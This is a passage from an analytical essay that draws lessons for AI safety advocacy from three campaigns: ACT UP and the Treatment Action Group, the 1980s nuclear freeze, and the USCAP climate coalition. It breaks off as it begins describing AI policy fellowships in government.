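The activists' new expertise set them apart from the rest of ACT UP. One member described a meeting, in about 1990, of the Treatment and Data Committee, where Harrington, Eigo and Barr worked. A core group tossed acronyms at each other and complained of overwork while 20 or 30 people sat mostly silent at the back.

Most of the leading treatment activists were well-educated white men, and they could get meetings that others could not. Maxine Wolfe of ACT UP's Women's Caucus recalled that to get a single meeting with Hoth, women had to stage a sit-in at his office, telephone constantly and confront him in front of 5,000 colleagues. They urgently needed to discuss the official definition of AIDS, which left out symptoms that only women had, so women with those symptoms could not get the benefits that came with a diagnosis. Many trials also excluded women who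 might become pregnant.

The women's pressure won a national conference on women and HIV in December 1990. As it closed, Risa Dennenberg and two others ran into members of the Treatment and Data Committee who were crossing the hotel lobby on their way to a social event with the officials the women had been fighting. Women activists in ACT UP proposed a six-month moratorium on face-to-face meetings with government officials.

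Dennenberg wrote of her fury at that encounter, and she and Wolfe seem to have objected to unequal access at least as much as to access itself. As long as officials could choose which activists to befriend, they had less reason to listen to the others. A moratorium would have taken that choice away. The women would have lost few meetings, while the men would have had to leave committees they had only just joined. Harrington could not believe that a faction wanted to give up the seats as soon as ACT UP had won them. Research would also have continued during the six-month moratorium, with nobody from the committee there to object to a bad trial.

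Harrington was still angry years later when he gave a talk in London. In *Former ACT UP/NY Scientific Wunderkind Denounces Movement As “Messianic Utopianism”*, he compared the early ACT UP to a religious movement, with arrests as its initiation rites and Fauci among its demons. He said some factions had demanded an end to trials 076 and 175 instead of proposing ways to improve them.

Trial 076 tested whether giving AZT to pregnant women with HIV would protect their babies from infection. The women who opposed it objected, among other things, that researchers were putting the fetus before the woman. In 1994 NIAID announced that more than a quarter of the babies in the placebo group had been infected, against 8 per cent of those whose mothers took AZT. Harrington's conclusion that activists can impede research as well as improve it is fair for this trial. But the women also won concessions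 while working from outside the agencies, including a change in the official definition of AIDS.

In January 1992 the core of the Treatment and Data Committee left ACT UP and formed the Treatment Action Group (TAG). Its founders no longer had to persuade a weekly meeting of hundreds of people before they acted, but they were also less accountable to the wider movement, as Epstein observes. They could no longer count on the same crowds. Harrington thought this mattered little by then, because a few phone calls could get the same results as a large demonstration. The novelist Sarah Schulman disagreed, believing that effective treatment activism had ended when direct action declined.

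### Had TAG been captured?

Other activists accused the insiders of coming to think like the people they lobbied. Jason Heyman, who wanted the Community Constituency Group to discuss alternative treatments, said the established activists had become a wall between outsiders like him and the establishment. Michelle Roland, a treatment activist in San Francisco, had watched colleagues "get seduced by the power, get seduced by the knowledge" and end up making conservative arguments. Garance Franke-Ruta, a member of TAG, said that the more its members learned, the less they felt able to ask for. TAG also accepted a small donation from Burroughs Wellcome, which made AZT.

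Their later quarrel over accelerated approval is a good test of this charge. Under that policy, the FDA could approve a drug because it improved a laboratory measurement, and the company had to confirm afterwards that the drug helped patients. For AIDS drugs, the usual measurement was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Activists had campaigned hard for faster approval on this basis.

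In 1993 two trials cast doubt on CD4 counts as evidence that a drug worked. The European Concorde trial gave AZT immediately to 877 infected people without symptoms and gave another 872 a placebo, generally until they fell ill. CD4 counts rose more in the first group, but 92 per cent of that group survived for three years, compared with 93 per cent of the second. An American trial tested AZT combined with ddC, which the FDA had approved the year before on the basis of CD4 counts. Among patients on the combination, 39 per cent became seriously ill or died, compared with 42 per cent on AZT alone and 43 per cent on ddC alone. These differences were not statistically significant.

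By 1994 TAG was urging the FDA not to invite the drug company Roche to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, one of a promising new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. TAG wanted a simple trial with as many as 5,000 patients to find out whether adding such a drug to patients' treatment delayed illness and death. Patients outside the trial could get saquinavir through an expanded access programme. POZ reported that many people with HIV feared TAG was taking a promising drug away from them. Gregg Gonsalves of TAG said that Project Inform and ACT UP were exaggerating the delay. Lein, by then at Project Inform, thought that TAG had lost touch with patients like those who rang her hotline asking for drugs. TAG's members, many of whom had HIV, rejected this criticism.

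Capture by officials or companies is a poor explanation for TAG's new position. TAG was criticising a policy that the FDA's commissioner had promised to keep, and obstructing a company that wanted to sell a drug. It also maintained that nobody had proved AZT effective in patients without symptoms, a position its donor cannot have liked. TAG had changed its mind after the two trials, some years after its founders first got their seats. Delaney had also taken part in the Community Constituency Group, and his organisation still supported accelerated approval, so having a seat cannot by itself explain the change.

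More plausibly, TAG had absorbed the outlook of the statisticians its founders had worked with for years, much as Kwak's officials absorb the assumptions of an industry they admire. If so, the statisticians' standards served it fairly well. A trial of ritonavir, a rival protease inhibitor, measured survival in 1,090 patients. Of those on the drug, 4.8 per cent died, against 8.4 per cent of those on placebo, and the FDA approved it in early 1996. But the result also supports TAG's critics, because it means that patients who had to wait for such drugs were running a real risk. Expanded access could not have protected them all. In the summer of 1995, 18,500 people entered lotteries for about 3,600 places in the companies' programmes.

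The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval in late 1995 without the trial TAG wanted. The groups continued to cooperate despite the dispute. POZ later reported that TAG, Project Inform and ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee had signed a joint petition for access to a protease inhibitor.

### Conditions that other causes may lack

The Forge, an online magazine for organisers, credits ACT UP's success on access to drugs to an "inside/outside strategy". The protests got officials' attention, and the activists knew enough to say something useful once they had it. But the strategy also depended on circumstances that other movements can't easily reproduce.

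AIDS researchers had a practical reason to listen to anyone who could speak for patients, because they could not finish a trial if people with AIDS refused to join or secretly broke its rules. Roland later admitted that she had represented activists rather than people with AIDS in general, but researchers had few better guides to what patients would accept. AI companies do not need comparable volunteers to train a model, and the people a future accident might hurt have no way to withhold their cooperation.

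The parallel track was also an unusually easy request to grant. Fauci could start it under his own authority, and Bristol-Myers was willing to supply the drug. NIAID, the companies and the activists all wanted treatments that worked, though they disagreed about how to test them and how soon to release them. AI safety groups usually ask for restrictions on companies. These often require legislation, and the companies have more reason to fight them.

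The activists also benefited from existing disagreements among experts. Government statisticians had already been criticising how doctors designed trials, and ACT UP took their side. AI safety groups may be able to do something similar, since AI researchers disagree about the risks of their own systems.

TAG itself later tried to influence research in which patients had no such standing. In 1992 Gonsalves and Harrington read every NIH-funded AIDS research grant, including those for laboratory work. They acknowledged that activists' expertise in drug trials came from experience, which most activists lacked in basic science. Even so, their report on how badly the NIH coordinated its AIDS research reached Senator Edward Kennedy, who used it as the basis for an amendment to strengthen the agency's Office of AIDS Research.

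## The nuclear freeze campaign and the politicians who adopted it, 1980 to 1984

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze asked the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check that the other had stopped. No single official could grant this, whereas a few years later Anthony Fauci could grant AIDS activists their parallel track on his own authority. By 1984 senators, House members and the Democratic presidential candidate had all taken up "the freeze", though they often meant different things by it.

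### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, a former editor at a peace research institute in Stockholm, was studying for a doctorate in military policy when she spoke to an anti-nuclear organisation in December 1979. Its backers wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she told them most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

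Four peace groups published Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It was only four pages long, but she later filled in the details. A freeze would end the production of plutonium and uranium for weapons, the assembly of warheads, and the testing, production and deployment of nuclear missiles and new nuclear bombers. Each country could repair its existing weapons or replace them with the same type, but could not improve them. This would have stopped the MX, a new American land-based missile with ten warheads, and the missiles that NATO planned to put in Western Europe.

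Forsberg thought the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a freeze would put neither country at a disadvantage. She also thought the next generation of missiles would make war more likely, because they could destroy the other side's weapons before launch, giving both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. President Reagan's officials replied that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it there. Some supporters of arms control worried instead that a freeze would take years to negotiate and would distract from SALT II, an arms treaty that the two countries had signed but the Senate had not ratified.

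The campaign planned to win over peace groups first, then larger organisations and the public, and only then to enter electoral politics. But enthusiasts in western Massachusetts, to the leaders' dismay, put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that voted on a freeze backed it. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied for it in New York. That autumn, by Wittner's count, voters approved it in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found that over 70 per cent of Americans supported it.

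Reagan was then rapidly expanding the nuclear arsenal, and some of his officials had talked of fighting and surviving a nuclear war. David Gergen, his communications director, later recalled that many in the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program".

### How the demand changed in Congress

On 10 March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution, and two allies introduced the same text in the House. Forsberg had written that the two countries should adopt a freeze. The senators wrote that the countries should "decide when and how to achieve" one (the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* prints the full text). A president could satisfy this by opening talks about timing, and the resolution was nonbinding. But it gave a campaign of town meetings a proposal in Congress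 with sponsors from both parties.

Opponents soon backed a different freeze, proposed by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, that would begin only after both sides had cut their forces to equal, lower levels. Until then, each could keep building. Reagan endorsed this version, which fitted his existing policy. The historian Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, found a memo in which James Cicconi, a White House aide, recommended adopting "freeze language". Without it, Cicconi wrote, the administration would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement".

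In June the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favour, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. The resolution that reached the full House also called for approval of SALT II. On 5 August William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, moved to replace its text, and the House agreed by 204 votes to 202. Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982) summarises Broomfield's text as urging an agreement that would freeze forces "at equal and substantially reduced levels", much as Jackson and Warner had proposed. The House then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125. At least 69 of the members who voted for it had not voted for Broomfield's motion, and they could now tell their constituents that they had supported a freeze of some kind.

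Freeze supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats in the November 1982 elections. In December, Congress withheld the money Reagan wanted to start building the MX missile immediately. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the campaign with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history, although Congress had only delayed the money.

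The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new freeze resolution in 1983 by 27 votes to 9. When it reached the House floor in March, members refused to exempt Reagan's build-up or to make the freeze merely an option, as NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported. Opponents then tried to delay and amend the resolution. The debate took 42 hours over six days, according to MacKay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* (1983). On 4 May the House passed the amended text by 278 to 149.

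The first objective in that text was still to negotiate an "immediate, mutual and verifiable freeze", with reductions to follow. But the amendments changed what a vote for it committed anyone to:

- The freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a "reasonable, specified period of time", which the negotiators would choose.
- Until the two countries ratified an agreement, the United States could go on modernising and deploying nuclear weapons to maintain its deterrent, as Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) summarises the clause. NATO's planned missiles could also go ahead.
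- The freeze would cover air defences against nuclear bombers, which Forsberg had left out. Critics pointed out that this would make an agreement much harder to negotiate and verify.

The second change did less damage than it might seem, because a mutual freeze could never have bound the United States before the Soviet Union agreed to it. But the change made it easy for members of Congress to vote for both the freeze and the weapons it would stop.

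Both sides claimed victory. Supporters said they had kept the freeze ahead of reductions. House Republican leader Bob Michel said that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". Reagan called the final text "greatly improved" but too inconsistent to support (Reagan Library, 1983).

On 24 May, less than three weeks later, the House approved money for the MX by backing the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, a panel Reagan had appointed. Reagan thanked members of both parties in another statement held by the Reagan Library. The Senate never passed a freeze. On 31 October Kennedy offered his original resolution as an amendment to a debt ceiling bill, and senators voted 58 to 40 to table it, effectively rejecting it. The sponsors had expected to lose but wanted every senator on record before the election year.

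### The case that politicians absorbed the campaign

Maar argues that politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections and then weakened the proposal. The MX vote is his main evidence that their support was mostly rhetorical. He thinks Hatfield and Edward Markey, Kennedy's House ally, were probably sincere, but that many of their colleagues liked the idea without being committed to it.

David Meyer, who studies protest movements, focused more on American institutions than on the motives of individual politicians. In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), he used the freeze to examine how those institutions cope with dissident movements, and argued that they reflect the thinking of James Madison, who helped draft the Constitution. Madison wanted to divide power widely so that no faction could take control. In such a system, a movement can easily find a legislator to sponsor its cause,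 but it needs majorities in two chambers and usually a willing president to change policy. The sponsor can benefit from the movement's support immediately, while the movement has to wait for a change in policy and may have its demand weakened at every stage.

Adopting a movement's slogan differs from the co-optation Selznick described, in which critics get a place inside the organisation, because officials need not give the movement's leaders anything. Officials can also take over a movement's moral appeal without using its slogan. In March 1983, during the House debate on the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles. A Heritage Foundation writer had boasted that such a programme "would turn the grass-roots nuclear freeze movement inside out". People who feared nuclear war could now support a president who promised to protect them from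 it without giving up any weapons.

The votes fit the absorption argument well, but they don't show that the campaign achieved nothing, and neither Meyer nor Maar thinks it achieved nothing. Meyer argues in the chapter *How the Cold War Was Really Won* that the Western peace movements of the 1980s made an aggressive security policy politically untenable by changing alliances and political culture. His disagreement with the campaign's defenders is therefore narrower than it first appears.

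### The case that the pressure worked

Wittner thinks the freeze campaign changed Reagan's policy. In April 1982, weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner that officials had seen the campaign as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

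Wittner also credits the freeze and its allies abroad with the arms agreements of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which is harder to establish. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who made those agreements possible, took power in 1985, when the campaign was already fading. Wittner answers that Gorbachev often met Western disarmament activists and took up their ideas. That is a reason to credit the wider movement, but it doesn't show how much the American campaign contributed.

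The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who took part in the freeze movement as a student, makes a more limited claim. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) summarises his earlier research, which found that Reagan's administration wanted to finish modernising its weapons before entering new arms talks, but that pressure from the freeze made it start talking sooner and speed up work on its own proposals. The administration never adopted a freeze, and Knopf found that protesters had little influence over the terms once serious negotiations began.

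Meyer points out that events that frighten people into protesting may also push a government towards talks, so the talks might have happened without the protest. Knopf tried to separate the effect of protest from that of the events with a statistical analysis of American decisions during the Cold War. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, he reports that, after allowing for other factors, protest was a significant source of decisions to seek strategic arms control.

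In May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, Reagan committed himself to talks on missiles in Europe. The freeze campaign had held its first national conference only two months earlier. An account from the History News Network suggests that Reagan was mainly accommodating European allies, who faced large protests at home, so the American campaign deserves little credit for that decision. The timing of the talks on long-range weapons fits Knopf's argument better. The administration had announced them in the autumn of 1981 but made no progress. Reagan publicly invited the Soviet Union to negotiate reductions three weeks after the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution appeared, and at the end of May 1982 he announced that talks would open in June.

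White House memos from that spring show that officials were alarmed, but most of those Maar describes are about how to win over the public, not what to offer Moscow. This is good evidence that the campaign affected what Reagan said and perhaps when he negotiated, but much weaker evidence that it affected what he wanted from the negotiations. Many observers thought his opening proposals were designed to produce a stalemate. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in late 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations later used the strategic talks to support American military primacy, which was not the goal of the Central Park marchers.

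The two arguments are compatible. The votes in Congress show that politicians could support the freeze without accepting its consequences, but the dates and memos suggest that its popularity helped hurry Reagan into talks.

### Who decides what a slogan means

The campaign had made its demand easy to reinterpret. The National Academies observed that no authoritative statement set out in detail what a freeze would contain. Forsberg had worked out many of the details, but town meetings, churches and members of Congress had endorsed only a one-sentence demand. Some arms control experts who doubted that a freeze was practical endorsed it anyway to press Reagan to negotiate. Once Kennedy, Jackson and Broomfield each had a version, the campaign could not stop any of them from calling it a freeze. A government could reinterpret a call to pause AI development in the same way, for instance by answering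 it with a voluntary agreement.

The campaign also lost support when it insisted on the freeze's original meaning. In December 1983 its national conference decided to ask Congress to cut off money for testing nuclear warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped as well. This would have had the force of law, unlike the vaguer version the House had already passed, which stopped no weapons. But members could no longer support the freeze and also vote for the MX missile, and the number of supporters in Congress fell.

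The campaign might have done better to say in 1982 that it would count a vote for the MX missile as a vote against the freeze. Voters could then have distinguished committed supporters from the rest before the midterm elections. The campaign would probably have lost some sponsors for its resolution, in a year when one member switching sides would have changed the result of the House vote, but the resolution couldn't have stopped the MX anyway.

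The 1984 Democratic platform did include the more precise demand. The party promised that its president would begin temporary, mutual halts to several kinds of testing and deployment on his first day in office, and then negotiate a full freeze. Walter Mondale ran on that promise and lost to Reagan.

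## Environmental groups that negotiated a climate bill with industry, 2007 to 2010

The freeze campaign let politicians decide what its slogan meant. A generation later, several large American environmental groups instead worked out the details of a climate law with companies that the law would regulate, and took the result to Congress.

They wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which a government limits total emissions, lowers the limit over time, and makes polluters hold a permit for every ton they emit. Companies may trade the permits, so those that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to those that can't.

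Congress had already used this method in 1990 to cut the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain. Fred Krupp, who ran the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), had backed that programme alongside the electricity executive Jim Rogers and the first President Bush. The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, recounts that the programme cut pollution further, and at lower cost, than expected. Many environmentalists concluded that they could pass a climate law in the same way.

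In January 2007 Krupp's group helped launch the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Pew Charitable Trusts' *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action* (2007) lists its founders as four environmental organisations and ten companies, including General Electric, BP America and Rogers's Duke Energy. More companies joined later. Members paid $100,000 a year, and chief executives took part in the bargaining themselves.

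The environmental groups negotiated with industry because they needed Republican votes. Democrats from states that depended on coal and oil would oppose any limit on carbon, so a bill could not pass without some Republicans, and the groups assumed that business leaders could deliver them. They had some reason to hope for Republican support. In 2003, six Republicans voted for a cap-and-trade bill from John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, which lost in the Senate by 55 votes to 43. When McCain ran for president against Barack Obama in 2008, both candidates supported some version of cap and trade.

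### What the companies received

USCAP published its detailed plan on 15 January 2009, days before Obama took office. Its main concessions to industry were free permits and offsets.

USCAP proposed that the government give away many of the permits at first, instead of auctioning them, and phase out the free permits later. At the launch, according to Carbon Tax Center's *USCAP Blueprint Chorus Sings Complex Tune to Half-Empty Caucus Room* (2009), the head of the power company Exelon said that 40 per cent of the free permits would go to electric utilities. In May the two Democrats in charge of the House bill, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, made the electricity industry a similar offer. Their *Proposed Allowance Allocation* (2009) set aside 35 per cent of all permits for it, enough to cover 90 per cent of the industry's emissions at the time.

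Suppose a utility emits 100 tons of carbon dioxide and receives 90 free permits. It has to cut ten tons or buy ten permits, whereas under a full auction it would have to buy a permit for every ton it emitted. It still has a reason to cut more than ten tons, because it can sell the permits it saves. Free permits don't change the cap, but their value goes to the utility instead of the government, which could have spent the money on clean energy or returned it to households. Waxman and Markey presented the free permits as protection for customers, since state regulators control what local electricity distributors charge.

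Offsets could weaken the cap. An offset is a credit for reducing emissions somewhere the cap does not apply, such as by preserving a forest that would otherwise be cut down. USCAP's *Summary Overview* (2009) proposed an annual limit on offsets that would start at two billion tons and that a new board could raise. The whole country emitted roughly seven billion tons a year at the time. If companies bought offsets for reductions that would have happened anyway, total emissions would exceed the cap, so USCAP recommended strict standards for offsets.

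On 6 July 2009, ten days after the House passed the bill, the utilities' trade association asked the Senate for a larger share of free permits and a slower phase-out. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, replied in *Changing Climate Bill to Give More Allowances to Electric Utilities* that this was more likely to hurt consumers than help them, and that the House had set the existing share as part of a political compromise.

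### A vote in the House but none in the Senate

The House passed the Waxman-Markey bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against. If those eight had voted no, the bill would have lost by 220 to 211, so the effort to win Republicans mattered. The White House's help in rounding up the last votes also mattered, and an aide to Markey said the bill would not have passed without it.

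A Senate committee approved a similar bill from John Kerry and Barbara Boxer on 5 November, as Ramseur and Kaplan (2010) record in *Emission Allowance Allocation to Electricity Local Distribution Companies (LDCs)*. The full Senate never voted on it or on any of the versions that followed. Under the Senate's rules, opponents can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Democrats and their allies held exactly 60 seats in late 2009, but some of those senators came from coal and oil states and would not support a cap. In January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, won a special election in Massachusetts, which left Democrats and their allies with 59 seats.

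By then Republicans had become much harder to recruit. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, had spent the summer of 2009 shouting down Democrats at town hall meetings over health reform and the climate bill. In the 2010 party primaries, its voters and donors began defeating Republicans they considered too moderate. McCain faced such a challenge and gave no help. Then on 20 April a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made it harder to offer oil-state senators the concessions they wanted. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up in July 2010, when no Republican supported any version of the bill.

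### Skocpol's explanation

The Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned Skocpol's study, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. She compared the climate campaign with the campaign for health reform, which the same Congress enacted in March 2010.

The climate and health reform campaigns both made deals with industry. But the health reformers also had Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations with affiliates in dozens of states. It spent $47 million over two years, much of it on local groups that could press their own representatives. The coalition wanted a government-run insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. When it failed to win this, it dropped the demand and kept pushing for the rest of the bill. Skocpol thinks this pressure helped keep House Democrats from abandoning health reform after Brown's election.

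Climate campaigners spent heavily on public persuasion. Al Gore's organisation alone spent about $80 million to $100 million a year, and another group, Clean Energy Works, reportedly sent about 200 organisers to 28 states after the House vote. Skocpol complains that the insiders wrote the bill while everyone else advertised the general idea of climate action, under slogans such as "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". Opponents told families that the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 per cent of respondents said they understood what cap and trade meant.

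She also argues that the bargain inside USCAP favoured the companies. A company could help write the bill in the hope of favourable terms while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the same bill. The environmental groups had no such alternative. Campaigning for tougher terms would have broken up the coalition, so they kept conceding. Krupp had built his career on agreements with business and could hardly abandon the largest one.

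Finally, Skocpol argues that the environmentalists should have seen Republican opposition coming, and she has good evidence for it. The League of Conservation Voters scores every member of Congress each year on how often they vote its way on environmental issues. The average Democrat scored 29 points higher than the average Republican in 1990, 63.5 points higher in 2000, and 73.5 points higher in 2010. One campaigner told Skocpol, "We invested a lot in John McCain," but McCain's scores from 2007 to 2009 were lower than those of the Republican leadership.

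David Roberts, a journalist at the environmental magazine Grist, partly defended the campaigners in *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*. He pointed out that when USCAP's negotiations began, many people on the centre-left expected politics to become more moderate, and few of them foresaw the Tea Party. But the voting scores were public well before the Tea Party existed, so his point is a better excuse for failing to foresee the protests than for relying on Republican votes.

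### The replies

Eric Pooley defended USCAP in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He had written a book about the climate campaign, which Skocpol used heavily, and had then gone to work for EDF. He argued that USCAP was the main reason the bill passed the House, because Congress could no longer assume that all of American business was opposed. He said the campaigners had always wanted public pressure too, but failed to build it in time. He also blamed the bill's failure on the recession, Obama's decision to put health reform first, and the oil industry, which began seriously opposing the bill only after the House vote.

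Skocpol answers that the House still passed the climate bill during the recession, and Congress still passed health reform. This shows that a large bill could pass in a bad economy, but not that the recession hurt both bills equally. A writer at Time noted that health insurance was related to economic insecurity, while cap and trade would have raised energy bills. The Daily Beast's *Why Did Cap and Trade Fail?* argued that people had been happy to believe in climate action until it looked likely to cost them something.

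The evidence about White House priorities is mixed too. Obama's aides did put health reform first, but Skocpol heard the same complaint about absent leadership from the health reformers, whose bill passed. When climate lobbyists asked for more of the president's time, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them "to get me some Republicans". A speech from Obama seems unlikely to have won any Republicans over, since George Voinovich, then a Republican senator, told the Time writer that if Obama was for something, "we had to be against it".

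The 60-vote rule is harder to dismiss. A procedure called budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass some tax and spending bills with a simple majority, and Democrats used it to finish health reform. Joe Romm, a climate blogger, wrote in Grist that failing to secure it for the climate bill was probably the biggest mistake. He drew on Pooley's book, which says that Reid told Krupp and Rogers at a March 2009 meeting that he might try reconciliation, and that they talked him out of it. Pooley writes that Rogers saw the 60-vote threshold as insurance that the bill would meet his specifications.

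If that account is right, one of USCAP's leading companies wanted the bill to stay hard to pass, because a bill that needs more votes has to include more concessions to its critics. EDF's director sided with the company. This episode is the clearest example of the lopsided bargain Skocpol described, though she gave it little attention.

Reid might have failed anyway. Skocpol reported in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats voted with Republicans in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. With that many Democrats opposed to using reconciliation, two lobbyists in Reid's office probably didn't determine the outcome.

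### Would pressure from outside have worked?

Skocpol thinks a future bill will still need negotiated compromises with business, along with a broad network of groups that can push for it. She also suggests returning most of the money from permits to citizens as an annual payment, so that people can see what they would gain.

Her evidence that such a network would have changed the outcome is weak. The Time writer found nothing in her study to show that Health Care for America Now had changed any votes, and the Senate insiders she interviewed dismissed its efforts. He credited health reform's success to deals with drug companies, insurers and wavering senators. The two bills also faced different obstacles. Health reform could pass with Democrats alone, and in December 2009 all 60 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it. The climate bill never had 60 votes, because several Democratic senators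 came from states that depended on coal or oil. Local organisers might have persuaded some of those senators, but nobody had built a network to do it.

USCAP's failure therefore shows only that its insider campaign was not enough in 2010. An outsider campaign would have faced the same Senate rule, coal states and Tea Party. The left-wing environmental groups that disliked USCAP did not get a law passed either, and Skocpol criticises them for never asking whether they should have helped pass a weak law and strengthened it later. Bill McKibben, who founded the climate group 350.org, questioned that approach in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*. He thought a partial reform was clearly worth having in health care, but that a small price on carbon might no longer help much because so much time had already passed.

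### What the concessions bought

The environmental groups in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) conceded free permits to companies, but they needed senators' votes, which the companies could not deliver. In the House, Representatives Waxman and Markey bargained directly with members for their votes, and the House passed their bill. A coalition in USCAP's position could at least ask a company to show which legislators' votes it can bring. It could also ask the company to stop paying for lobbying against the bill.

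The groups also made many of their concessions before the bargaining in Congress began. USCAP offered free permits in January 2009, and in July the utilities treated the House's version of that offer as a starting point. When a concession depends on a final vote, it is harder for the other side to accept it and then ask for more.

Some concessions are also easier to reverse than others. Free permits would have run out on a schedule. But by spring 2010 the Senate negotiators whom USCAP supported were willing to take away the Environmental Protection Agency's existing power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. Only another act of Congress could have restored it, and groups including the Sierra Club and Greenpeace objected strongly. AI safety groups face a similar choice when someone offers them federal rules in exchange for preempting state ones. Because the climate bill failed,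 the companies never got their free permits and the agency kept its power, though the campaign had used up several years and a great deal of donors' money.

### Did environmentalists make their cause partisan?

A different explanation begins long before USCAP. Jeffrey Heninger wrote a history of American environmentalism for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and drew lessons for AI activists in *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*. Concern for the environment had once been common in both parties. In the 1980s and early 1990s, he argues, climate scientists and environmentalists allied themselves with Democrats such as Al Gore and neglected Republicans who would still have listened. In 1993, Democrats proposed an energy tax that Heninger considers badly designed, and it failed. Fossil fuel companies took advantage of this to win over Republicans.

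His main advice is to build relationships with politicians, staff and think tanks on both sides, and to keep doing so after an issue starts to look partisan. He also warns against taking positions on unrelated subjects to please allies, because fewer people will agree with every position than with the original cause. He admits he is drawing on one movement, and he blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists.

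The dates fit Heninger's argument fairly well, since the gap in congressional voting scores grew little between 1970 and 1990 and then more than doubled in ten years. Republicans were turning against regulation in general during those years, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because surveys cited by Skocpol show that the parties' supporters moved further apart on the environment after 1987 than on any other group of issues. Skocpol puts more weight on the opponents, and cites a study that found conservative think tanks had ties to 130 of 141 books sceptical of environmentalism. If industry and its allies were determined to recruit the Republican Party, a few more friendly Republicans in 1990 might only have slowed them down. USCAP itself was an attempt to work with both parties, and McCain's retreat shows how quickly a sympathetic politician can withdraw support when his own voters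 punish him for it. Heninger could reply that 2007 was fifteen years too late for such an attempt.

AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* adds that partisanship led to fewer major laws and to executive policies that changed with each president. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is an exception to the first claim. Democrats passed it through reconciliation without a Republican vote. It relied on tax credits and subsidies instead of a cap, and put more federal money into clean energy than any earlier law. In July 2025 Republicans, who then controlled Congress and the presidency, used the same procedure to end the credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. They kept others, including credits for nuclear and geothermal plants.

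The repeal supports Heninger's warning that a cause tied to one party is set back when that party loses an election. But the law had been in force for almost three years by then, and there is no sign that Republicans would have voted for a comparable one in 2022. Laws passed by one party also aren't always repealed. The 2010 health reform survived a determined Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017.

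AI safety groups may not be able to get a law passed with one party's votes in this way. Reconciliation is for taxes and spending, which suited a bill made up of tax credits. A law requiring companies to test their models or report accidents would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since Brown's election.

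## Experts placed in and near government, 2023 to 2026

The environmental groups in USCAP hoped that companies would win senators' support for them. AI safety groups could help officials directly. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in government understood the technology, but a small network of researchers had already spent years studying its dangers. The network's funders could supply officials with trained staff, briefings and finished drafts.

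Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff put its grants for reducing AI risk at $330 million by 2023. They describe the field it funded as an elite-led project, unlike the mass movements for the climate or animal welfare. Many people in the field belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to determine how money and careers can do the most good.

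### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people with technical knowledge and pays them to work temporarily in a government office or think tank. The office gets their labor for free, which is an unusually generous form of the subsidy Hall and Deardorff described.

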